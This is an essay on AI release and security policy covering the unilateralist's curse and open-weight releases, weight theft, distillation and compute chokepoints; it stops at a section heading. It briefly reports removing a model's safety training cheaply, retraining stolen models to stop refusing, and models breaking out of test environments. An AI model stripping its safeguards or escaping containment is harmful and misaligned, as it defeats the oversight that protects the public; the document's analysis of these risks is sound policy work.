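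Armstrong thought the curse matters where no such protection exists. These cases include disasters so rare that institutions have never had to learn from them, such as the escape of a flu virus that researchers have deliberately made more dangerous. They also include products that governments are not equipped to control, such as leaded petrol in the 1920s, and technologies too new to have any rules. Armstrong thought that future AI, unlike the AI of 2016, would belong to all three categories.

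## Applying the unilateralist's curse to AI release and publication

A company that has trained an AI model can keep it private, let people use it through the company's servers, or publish its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with the weights can alter the model and run it on their own hardware. The unilateralist's curse applies to this choice if several developers could release something similar, everyone bears the consequences, nobody can undo the release, and developers disagree about whether it would do more good than harm.

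Publishing weights fits this description closely when more than one developer has a comparable model. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) points out that once people have copied the files, the developer has less power to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards. Access through a company's servers fits less well, because the company can watch for misuse, ban a customer or switch the model off. Some effects are still permanent, since competitors learn what is possible and can train their own models on the model's answers. Research papers are as hard to take back as weights, though readers need skill and hardware to use them.

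### Bostrom on openness

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 and put openness in its name. Over the following months, people argued about whether openness was wise. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) described disagreement even among AI safety researchers and noted that many people feared concentrating the power to create human-level AI. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) was the most thorough early analysis. Bostrom first released it as a technical report and published it in a journal the next year.

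Bostrom used "openness" mainly to mean publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as practicable. He expected the short-term effects to be good on the whole, but he worried about the last stage before superintelligence. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. If, for example, a method of controlling the AI takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system works, a leader less than six months ahead cannot do this work without losing its lead. Bostrom expected that if enough rivals were that close, at least one would go ahead without adequate safeguards.

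This last step has the same structure as the curse, since the least cautious developer decides for everyone. But Bostrom listed the curse paper in his references without discussing the curse in the text. The developers in his argument also take the risk partly because they are racing, so the argument combines two of the six early claims.

Bostrom's advice depended on what a developer shares. He thought sharing safety techniques was good unless it revealed too much else, and he welcomed openness about an organisation's goals and governance, which might help rivals trust each other. He thought openness about capabilities would help society prepare but might intensify a race. He considered source code and research less risky to share while advanced AI was far off, so a project could begin open and close later. But if a developer can reverse its policy, he noted, nobody can rely on that policy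 as a promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. OpenAI did later go from publishing most of its work to keeping its best models private.

Bostrom did not consider trained weights separately, and they change the argument in two ways. Anyone who downloads weights gets a trained model without paying for the computing power needed to train one, so publishing weights gives a capability to many more people than publishing an algorithm does. However, having the weights does not show anyone how to train the next model, so publishing them probably helps rivals catch up with the leader less than publishing methods does.

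### GPT-2, LLaMA and DeepSeek

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a plausible news story, but released only a small version, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" (quoted in ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model*, 2019). It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November.

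Others could build their own GPT-2 because OpenAI had described its method in a paper. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June 2019 that he had made a copy and would publish it, but he changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent Brown University graduates, trained their own full-size copy with about $50,000 of computing and released it in August. They argued that many others could do the same and that researchers needed such models to learn to detect machine-written text.

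This is the AI case closest to the model. Everyone involved professed to care about the public good, they judged the same step differently, and OpenAI's restraint lasted only until someone with a more favourable opinion acted. But the harm OpenAI feared did not appear. In November it reported no strong evidence of misuse. It also acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, and said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case. Gokaslan and Cohen may have been right, in which case independent actors corrected one developer's excessive caution.

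OpenAI hoped the test case would establish a norm. In a progress report that August, it predicted that staged release, combined with sharing models with selected partners, would be a foundation of responsible publication. But it never published the weights of its next model, GPT-3, and instead sold access through its servers, which was safer and more profitable.

Meta tried to share weights while keeping control of them. On 24 February 2023 it offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and hobbyists were soon running the smaller versions on laptops. Every recipient could release the files, so a single leak could end Meta's control. Nobody knows whether the person who leaked LLaMA considered the public good, so the case illustrates the danger of letting many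 people decide on a release better than it does honest misjudgement. Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for general download that July.

In January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model, R1. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had kept the weights of their leading models private, but one company's decision was enough to make this level of ability available to everyone. According to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), R1 came out 130 days after the first closed model that matched it. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around this time.

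DeepSeek's release also influenced other developers. Within days, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, which *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes with R1 in its timeline of major open-weight models. The basic model of the curse leaves out this kind of influence, in which one release persuades others that releasing is normal or that holding back has become pointless.

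### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, by contrast, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later found the flaw in HAWK, but did not put it on general sale. Anthropic believed that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, so it offered the model to organisations that could use it for defence, through Project Glasswing. It named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reported that it later invited about 150 more. Amazon, which also hosted the model, restricted it to an approved list. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) explained that this would let defenders strengthen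 their code first.

On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. In Fable 5, the public version, a weaker model answers questions on some dangerous topics, which happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards and went only to a small group of vetted users. According to the updates on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, US export controls then made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored it to some American organisations once the government approved. Withdrawing access in this way would not have been possible if the weights had been published.

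The curse probably mattered little in April, because few developers, if any, could have released a model as good at hacking. When only one company has an ability, its restraint delays the spread of that ability until others catch up. On 4 November, about seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher overall than Fable 5 on the index Raschka used.

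Open models seem to have been further behind in hacking than in general ability. The Decoder reported that British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, and found it far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking, though ahead of GLM-5.2, an open-weight rival. The institutes also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

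### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot took more care with the next model. It noticed that the model got better at exploiting software flaws as training continued, and traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in later training. It removed both before the open release but kept ordinary programming tasks.

Moonshot then measured the effect of the cuts on its own test, which *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes. The model gets the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and the program with its defences switched on. It has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the earlier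 Kimi K3 solved 33.3%. The precaution therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Anyone who downloads the weights can also try to train the missing skills back in.

Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This resembles the principle of conformity, because the decision depended on what others had already released as well as on Moonshot's own opinion of the danger. Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. The uncut K3.1 Pro would have beaten that score, but the released version does not, so attackers who could already download V4.1-Flash probably gained little from the release.

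The rule has two weaknesses. First, it sets no fixed limit, so Moonshot can publish more dangerous models as other companies build models that are better at hacking. Second, it compares open models with closed ones. Moonshot justified the release by saying that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, but the owner of a closed model can refuse requests and ban attackers, so a less capable open model may still do more harm.

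### Honest misjudgement or self-interest?

The curse attributes harmful releases to honest overestimates of their benefits, but many of these companies also had a commercial reason to publish. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it lacked computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that publishing the weights would let other organisations run K3 on their own machines, spreading it far beyond what Moonshot could host. American companies were already building on earlier Kimi models, according to Fortune (2026). The K3 weights also came with a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, which is hard to explain if the only aim was to benefit the public.

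Bostrom had described such motives in his openness paper. A software firm may give away its product to sell related services, and a laboratory that lets its staff publish can hire better researchers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that publishing openly was more about culture than business, but that it also made the company attractive to work for.

National policy can also encourage or discourage release. Beijing's municipal government promoted K3 in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). But in October 2026, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware. US officials considered banning open models in summer 2026 but decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

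The order in which companies release models also suggests self-interest. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind. The company with the best model can charge for access to it, while a trailing company may gain more by giving its model away. This is not conclusive, because the leader also has the most dangerous model and might keep it closed for that reason.

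Companies with closed models have interests of their own. The Batch's *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier* accuses some of them of portraying open models as dangerous and their own products as the defence. Anthropic's restraint with Mythos Preview impressed governments and large customers with the power of its technology. The danger may still be real, but outsiders cannot treat a company's caution as a neutral judgement.

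If self-interest drives releases, having more developers able to publish still makes a release more likely, because there is a greater chance that at least one of them would profit from it. The remedy is different, though, since a company that publishes its weights because it is short of chips has no reason to follow the principle of conformity unless customers, courts or governments give it one.

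### The case for openness

The curse matters here only if publishing weights does harm, and for most models so far it probably has not. Mozilla cites a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava diseases on phones with no signal.

A stronger argument for openness about advanced AI is that it allows outside scrutiny. Bostrom thought developers could more easily fool themselves about their AI's safety than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback on abilities. Outsiders might correct this bias, and they have less to gain from a quick launch. If they have the weights, they can also examine a model's internal workings and repeat tests without the developer's permission. Bostrom preferred partial openness, in which outsiders help with safety work and supervise a project's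 plans without receiving everything. This makes the outsiders less independent, since the developer chooses whom to let in.

Moonshot makes a similar argument about defence, that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. Project Glasswing reached perhaps 200 organisations in its first months, and everyone else had to wait. But attackers can use the same open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how one of them, GLM 5.3, turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes. In such cases, publishing weights takes away time that defenders need more than access to the model.

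Musk originally supported OpenAI because he wanted to "empower as many people as possible to have AI" so that no small group could dominate everyone else. Bostrom agreed that openness would make a monopoly less likely and counted this in its favour, but he thought it would also make coordination harder. If some future technology makes attack much easier than defence, the chance that nobody uses it falls with each additional independent group that has it. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether one fears concentrated power more than widespread access to destructive technology.

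It is also uncertain how widely open weights spread power. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Open weights of this size mainly benefit companies, universities and governments with large computers, or people who can rent them. Bostrom expected something like this when he argued that sharing algorithms would increase the influence of those who own computing power.

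The harm a release does depends on how soon another developer would have published something similar. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind closed ones on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* had earlier estimated a lag of eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six months on tests with public ones. A company that holds back delays the release of a dangerous ability by a few weeks if several other developers are about to publish it, and may delay it by many months if no one else has it.

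### What a developer or researcher can do

People who want to avoid a harmful release can still use the principle of conformity as a guide. For an AI model, it suggests roughly the following steps.

1. Find out how much of the benefit requires a permanent step. Access through a server, or for named testers, may provide most of it. A researcher who has found a flaw can warn those able to repair it before publishing, as Anthropic did with HAWK.
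2. Count the others who could release something similar and ask why they haven't. If a rival makes money by keeping its model closed, its silence says little about danger. The restraint of someone who would gain by publishing is better evidence. Leahy, for example, gave up the chance to be the first to publish a full copy of GPT-2.
3. Measure the dangerous ability with and without precautions, as Moonshot did, and leave outsiders time to check. Moonshot opened K3.1 Pro to users 12 days before it published the weights, which is short for this purpose.
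4. Ask other capable developers, and people who would bear the harm, whether the release is wise. If most of them think it isn't, hold back even if their arguments are unconvincing.
5. Release in stages, and decide beforehand what would stop the next one. In 2019 OpenAI said that a partner's findings or actual misuse could change its plans for GPT-2. This helps only if the stages are far enough apart for problems to appear.
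6. Treat "somebody has already released this" differently from "somebody will". A developer can check the first by testing the model that is already public. The second is a forecast that every developer can make about the others, and if they all act on it, they may all publish something that each of them would have preferred to keep private.

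## Information security: early warnings about theft from AI developers and what followed

Anthropic could limit Claude Mythos Preview to vetted organisations in April 2026 because nobody else had its weights. A thief with a copy could have used the model for anything. A developer can therefore keep a model private only as long as it can prevent theft, which is why some early researchers thought AI projects would need strong security.

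### How theft undoes caution

Suppose a company is nine months ahead of its rivals and wants to spend six months testing a new model. If the model's weights stay secure, the company finishes testing with a three-month lead. If a rival steals the weights two months into testing, the rival can use the untested model immediately, four months before the owner is ready. The owner then has little reason to finish the tests before launching.

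Fear of theft can be enough to shorten the tests. Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019), in *Information security careers for GCR reduction*, pointed out that a leading project will be more willing to carry out long safety checks if it is confident that nobody will steal the technology in the meantime. ("GCR" stands for global catastrophic risk.)

A thief can also evade the owner's safeguards by running the model unsupervised and retraining it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish reported in 2023 that they had undone the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model with one graphics chip and less than $200.

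Espionage can make a race more dangerous whichever side benefits. The online essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that this is because spies tend to shrink the leader's lead and increase enmity between competitors. In the 2013 race model with public capabilities, a leader with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5 accepts a 40% risk of disaster. If spying cuts the lead to 0.1, the risk rises to 80%, and if it also raises enmity to 0.8, the risk is about 88%. This result depends on the model, since Stafford and colleagues found cases in which a rival that catches up takes less risk.

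### What a thief can take

A thief gains the most from stealing a model's weights, because they contain the result of everything the company spent on data, research and computing power. Altman has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. Storing a stolen copy takes only disk space, though the thief still needs chips to run the model, whether bought, rented or smuggled.

The size of the weights helps defenders a little. A file of 1.4 terabytes, about the size of Kimi K3, takes roughly three hours to leave a network at one gigabit per second. If the owner limits outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second, copying it takes 13 days, which gives security staff much more time to notice.

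A method that makes training cheaper may fit into one document or an engineer's memory. Someone who steals it still has to pay for a training run, but can reuse it for every later model. Theft is also hard to distinguish from ordinary hiring, because researchers and interns who change employers carry ideas with them, as Bostrom noted in his paper on openness.

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. It requires only accounts with the company that sells access, not a break-in. The new model picks up many of the original's skills, and its maker decides which safeguards to include. AI companies usually forbid distillation in their terms of use, but people disagree about whether it is theft, partly because the same companies trained their own models on other people's writing.

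Insiders can access both model weights and methods. An employee may already have a password and a good reason to open the files, so defences against outsiders offer limited protection from insider theft.

### Who warned before 2018

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom 2011) classifies the ways in which true information can do harm. Its categories include enemy hazards, in which information makes an enemy stronger, and intellectual property hazards, in which a firm obtains a competitor's secrets, for instance by hiring its staff. Both cover theft from an AI developer, but neither is specific to AI. Bostrom's worry about AI in that paper was that a superintelligence might hack or talk its way out of confinement.

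One argument in the paper about military research does apply to AI. Bostrom supposed that a country's secrets might leak faster the further ahead it is, so that it can hide no more than about one generation of weapons. More research would then not lengthen its lead, and both sides would only get weapons that make war more destructive sooner. By the same reasoning, an AI developer with poor security may mostly speed up its rivals when it speeds up its own research.

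In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom made the warning specific to AI, writing that a powerful state might try to acquire foreign projects "through espionage, theft, kidnapping, bribery, threats, military conquest" or by other means. He compared several technology races between the great powers and noted that espionage had often helped the side that was behind. He wrote less about defence. The security problem he described was that members of an international project might use its discoveries to speed up secret projects of their own. He also expected that an advanced AI would eventually make secrets easier to keep, because it would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to bribe.

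Bostrom's openness paper discusses what developers choose to share but does not cover theft. Leading companies had fewer secrets then. Bostrom described how researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and sometimes released the code. OpenAI wrote in its April 2018 charter that it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce what it published, but that was after the cut-off for an early claim.

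The most detailed early warning was not public. In November 2017 an AI researcher asked Yudkowsky what a good AI project would look like. Yudkowsky, in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, replied that it would need, among other things, enough security to stop Russian intelligence agencies, for example, from taking the code. He described four grades:

- Token: strangers cannot wander through the building.
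- Improving: "your little brother" cannot steal the work. Staff encrypt files and sign non-disclosure agreements.
- Adequate: major governments cannot steal the work unnoticed without an unusual effort. Everyone goes through the kind of screening that governments use for security clearances, and the AI runs in a guarded room with no outside connection, not on Amazon's cloud.
- Excellent: military-grade protection. Yudkowsky thought that trying to get it would probably backfire, since he doubted that any organisation able to provide it would put the common good first.

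He expected a period of at least a year in which a careful team could not yet use its AI safely, while anyone else with the code could remove the precautions and run it at full power. If several intelligence agencies had copies, he thought at least one would misjudge the danger, and each would fear the others. This scenario combines the unilateralist's curse with a race. He also thought that leaked ideas alone might let a careless team build a dangerous system with a tenth of the labour.

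Yudkowsky did not publish the document until 30 May 2022, so it does not count as a public warning from before 2018. It is still good evidence that someone in this circle had worked out the threat in private. He worried mainly about the code, as one would expect from someone who had imagined AI as a clever program. In a large language model, however, the code is short and most of the value is in the weights.

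Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, also became secretive at about this time, citing reasons other than spying or theft. Its *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) announced that most of its results would stay private unless it specifically decided to release them. MIRI feared that its ideas about alignment might also help people build more capable AI, and it wanted its staff to spend their time on research instead of explaining themselves. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction to dangerous research it had seen.

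### How the warning became a standard

In a 2019 post, Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, expected states and others to attack leading AI projects with growing skill. They thought theft would make a malicious or careless group more likely to be the first to use advanced AI. They said this view was common among people who had studied the subject for several years, so it had probably circulated before anyone wrote it up in detail.

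Open Philanthropy had been looking since February 2018 for a security expert to help its grantees, but had not found one. Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated that organisations working on catastrophic risks could use between 3 and 15 such experts, and thought it more likely than not that the number would exceed 25 within ten years. One reader replied that their post had led to a six-month placement in security engineering at Google. Four years later, 80,000 Hours' *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* (2023) recommended the field to readers with some technical ability.

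Ladish, who had joined Anthropic's security team, and Lennart Heim, an AI governance researcher, looked more closely at the attackers in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (2022). They thought that a developer could keep out ordinary criminals with difficulty, but that keeping out a state would be extremely hard. The GPT-3 paper had 31 authors, and an attacker might break into any of their laptops. The Linux kernel alone has over 20 million lines of code that could contain flaws. Between 2011 and 2013, Chinese hackers targeted more than 100 American drone companies. Break-ins did not always require skilled spies, since the people who broke into the chip designer Nvidia in 2022 were apparently teenagers.

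Ladish and Heim expected states to spy on AI developers for economic gain as well as for military uses. They thought such espionage would be less of a concern if states did not recognise AI's strategic importance. One reader doubted that espionage mattered much, because very little research passes between AI researchers that way. This objection was reasonable while companies published most of their methods, but it weakened as they stopped doing so.

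In May 2024 RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues. They described 38 ways to attack a developer and defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources of the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
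| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Level 4 is close to what Yudkowsky called adequate in 2017, since a state could still steal the weights, but only with an unusual effort. RAND advised developers to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, give fewer people access to them, set up programmes against insider theft, and hire outsiders to test their defences. It judged that no developer could yet reach level 5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

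### What people have stolen since 2022

The clearest public theft of commercial weights happened in October 2022, when hackers broke into NovelAI, a small company that sells story and picture generators. Its image model soon appeared on file-sharing sites. Other weights have leaked through people who had permission to use them. This happened to Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and to the French company Mistral in January 2024, when an employee of one of its customers posted an older model.

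Early in 2023, a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed new technology. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024 and reported that the hacker took details from these discussions but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

The best-documented insider case involves Linwei Ding, a Google engineer. Starting in May 2022, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account, mostly about Google's AI chips and the software that links them into supercomputers. He copied the text into a notes app on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge to make it look as if he was in the office. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024.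 In January 2026, a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

Ding's case comes closest to Bostrom's warning, since economic espionage requires intending to benefit a foreign government or knowing that the theft will do so. But Ding was also building his own start-up in China, and the public record does not show that the Chinese government sent him. Other disputes are purely commercial. In August 2025, Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of taking secrets about its Grok chatbot after accepting a job at OpenAI.

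Distillation has happened on a much larger scale. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek published R1, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. The millions of exchanges with Chinese companies that Anthropic reported in February 2026 average about 670 per fraudulent account. Any one of these accounts could pass for a busy customer's, which helps explain why such copying is hard to stop. Outsiders cannot tell how much the copying contributed to the Chinese models, whose developers also have skilled researchers.

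Anthropic had two further lapses in spring 2026. In March it accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April Bloomberg reported that a few people had gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's outside vendors. Neither incident is known to have exposed model weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the intruders' access to Mythos Preview.

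No theft of the weights of a leading company's best model is publicly known. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a spy agency with a copy would want to keep it secret, and the victim might not know or might not say. Such a theft may also gain the thief less than the early warnings implied. The best open-weight models were only about four months behind closed ones in 2026, so stealing a typical leading model would have saved about that much time, though stealing Mythos Preview would have saved more because of its hacking skills.

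Bostrom's 2014 warning has therefore held up in part. He named an attacker and several of its methods, and both espionage and insider theft have since become real problems for AI developers. There is no public record yet of a state acquiring a whole foreign project, as he described. He also did not describe distillation, which became important because companies sell access to their models. The warning could have failed if AI researchers had kept publishing everything of value, as they largely did in 2014. Still, it is easy to predict that people will try to steal a technology once it is worth billions.

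### What developers promise to stop

Anthropic introduced stricter security with its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025. It announced more than 100 controls, including limits on outgoing traffic and a requirement that a second person approve certain actions. The company said these should stop most attackers, including organised criminals, but its claim did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target it. RAND's third level covers insiders, so the claim fell short of that level.

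In February 2025, Google DeepMind used RAND's scale in its own safety framework. It recommended roughly level 2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, level 3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate it. Google thought the whole industry should meet these levels, but the recommendations don't show which level its own systems had reached.

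Anthropic thus did not promise to stop a determined state, the attacker Bostrom worried about, and Google reserved that level of protection for future models. After leaving Anthropic, Ladish gave a talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, in which he argued that the problem is solvable but that companies still have a lot of work to do.

Weights are hard to protect partly because companies sell AI as a product. A company with millions of customers keeps working copies of its weights in many data centres, and other firms often own the buildings. Yudkowsky's guarded room with no outside connection would suit a secret project much better. Security also costs money and slows research, so a careless developer may get ahead, as one reader of Ladish and Heim's post pointed out. Models have also broken out of test environments, so developers now have to guard their systems against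 the AI inside them as well as people outside.

### What secrecy costs

Tighter security usually means fewer people can see how a company builds and tests its models. Outside researchers are then less likely to find mistakes, and governments and rivals cannot easily check what the company tells them. OpenAI told its employees and board about the 2023 breach, but not the public or the FBI, and the breach became public only when a newspaper reported it more than a year later.

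MIRI admitted that its policy would make it harder to work with outside researchers who cared about the same problems, and called this "a real cost". Secrecy can even attract spies, because, as Bostrom warned in *Information Hazards*, an enemy who notices a clumsy attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable.

There is some evidence that privacy helps people think. MIRI's researchers reported that they could explore ideas more freely in confidential meetings. Bostrom cites a study of the committee that sets American interest rates, whose members seemed to voice less dissent after it began publishing detailed transcripts. Neither example shows whether outsiders would have caught errors that the participants missed.

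In his openness paper, Bostrom pointed out that secrecy stops outsiders from making an AI more powerful as well as from making it safer. Secrecy harms safety overall only if safety work gains more from outside help than other work does, which he thought plausible. A company that follows his advice to be selective about openness can publish its safety test results and still guard its weights. He also suggested that a neutral organisation that all sides trust could monitor the progress of several developers.

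Zabel and Muehlhauser mentioned cryptography as another way to build trust. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. With such tools, a developer might one day show a rival how it is using its computing power without sharing its files.

Some checks still require people to examine the model itself. Amodei promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", which would give them some of an employee's opportunities to steal. A developer can reduce that risk by making them work on its own machines, with no way to copy the weights, but this gives it more control over what they can examine.

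## Compute as a chokepoint

Chips are much harder to copy than software, and even someone who has stolen a model's weights or training methods needs chips to use them. A government that wants to influence who builds advanced AI may therefore have more success controlling computing power, or "compute", than controlling ideas. Two early writers made parts of this argument, although neither expected the kind of AI it now applies to.

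### Two early arguments

Bostrom argued in 2002 that bans on technologies will be evaded, but he left room for an exception when a technology depends on rare materials or large manufacturing plants. Elsewhere in the paper he gave nuclear weapons as a contrasting case, because their makers need rare isotopes and large plants that outsiders can identify. This implies that governments have a better chance of controlling a technology if it depends on a few big factories. Bostrom did not apply this to computers, so the paper deserves credit for the general rule but not for foreseeing that it would cover AI.

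The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen (2012), in *Slowing Moore's Law*, applied similar reasoning to chips. Moore's law is the long-running tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. Branwen argued in four steps:

1. Whole brain emulation needs enormous computing power. Published estimates ran from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴³ operations per second.
2. Computers will reach that level only if chips keep improving for many more years.
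3. The best chips come from a small number of extremely expensive factories.
4. States can find those factories and control them, so worldwide regulation could delay emulation.

Good evidence supported the third step. About 20 companies had made chips of an older generation, but only five were making the newest. One new factory in Taiwan was costing more than $9 billion. In 2010, a power cut of 0.07 seconds at a single Toshiba plant reduced the world's flash memory output that quarter by about 7.5%. Branwen also thought that nobody could run a competitive chip factory in secret, the way criminals run heroin laboratories, because it needs vast clean rooms and tens of megawatts of electricity.

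Branwen did not advocate this, and pointed out that slower economic growth leads to deaths. The essay also predicted with near certainty that no country would bomb chip factories to delay AI, since the United States had not attacked the Soviet nuclear programme when it had a much better reason to.

Branwen thought AI written from scratch might need far less computing power than an emulation, if programmers found shortcuts that evolution had missed. Slower chips would then make such AI more likely to arrive before emulations. Regulating chip factories would not stop Yudkowsky's seed AI, which needed only a desktop computer. Branwen was right that chip factories were a point of control, but he applied the idea to emulations, which never arrived.

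Anthony Berglas had come closer to the modern argument a few years earlier, as Branwen discovered after writing the essay. Berglas wanted a moratorium on faster computers to "starve any Artificial Intelligence of computing power". He reasoned that a small team anywhere might write the final program, but that nobody could make advanced chips in a garage, and he compared chips to nuclear fuel. He later stopped believing that restricting hardware could work.

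### Why deep learning made the argument stronger

Deep learning made AI depend on hardware as heavily as Branwen had expected emulation to. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) reports that the compute used to train notable systems grew about 350 million times in 13 years. Performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, which accounts for a roughly 40- to 90-fold increase. Most of the rest came from developers spending more and linking more chips together. As a result, a leading AI project now fills a building the size of several football fields, when it might still fit in a basement if better chips alone had driven progress.

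Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI:

- Outsiders can detect it. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, about as much as 20,000 American homes.
- Its owner can exclude people from it. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect an unwelcome user, whereas nobody can take back an algorithm after publication.
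- Inspectors can measure it, by counting chips and multiplying by their speed.
- Few companies supply it.

They rate data, algorithms and skilled people lower on most of these properties. They acknowledge that someone could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that a satellite picture of a data centre does not show what its computers are doing. A government therefore needs the owner's cooperation to find out whether a dangerous model is in training there.

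Governments can use compute to see who is building advanced AI, to decide who gets the means to build it, and to punish developers who break the rules. President Biden attempted the first in October 2023 with an executive order that required American companies to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations and any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of that size, running at full speed, would reach the reporting threshold for a training run in about 12 days. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but the second use, deciding who gets chips, has survived several changes of policy.

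### From lithography machines to data centres

A chokepoint is a stage in a supply chain with so few suppliers that a government can restrict access there. AI chips pass through several. The first is extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns onto silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines for it, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. TSMC in Taiwan uses these machines to manufacture most of the world's advanced AI chips, largely to Nvidia's designs. The chips then go into data centres, many of which belong to a few large cloud companies that rent out access to the chips.

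| Stage | Main suppliers | Share of the market |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | All of it |
| Contract manufacturing of advanced chips (10 nanometres and below) | TSMC, then Samsung | About 90% and 10% in 2020 |
| Design of graphics chips for data centres | Nvidia | Over 90% in the early 2020s |
| Cloud computing outside China | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Most of it in 2024 |

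The Nvidia figure overstates the company's hold on AI because it covers only graphics chips. Google, for example, trains models on chips it designs itself. But TSMC also makes chips for Nvidia's rivals, so the supply chain is narrower in manufacturing and lithography than in chip design. Even data centres, the last stage, were fairly concentrated in 2023, when only about 140 exceeded 100 megawatts.

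No single country contains the whole chain. The United States can restrict what TSMC makes in Taiwan because US export law covers foreign products that depend on American technology, but it needs Dutch cooperation to restrict sales of ASML's machines. Other countries have chokepoints too. China responded to the American controls by restricting exports of raw materials that chipmakers need.

### The American controls

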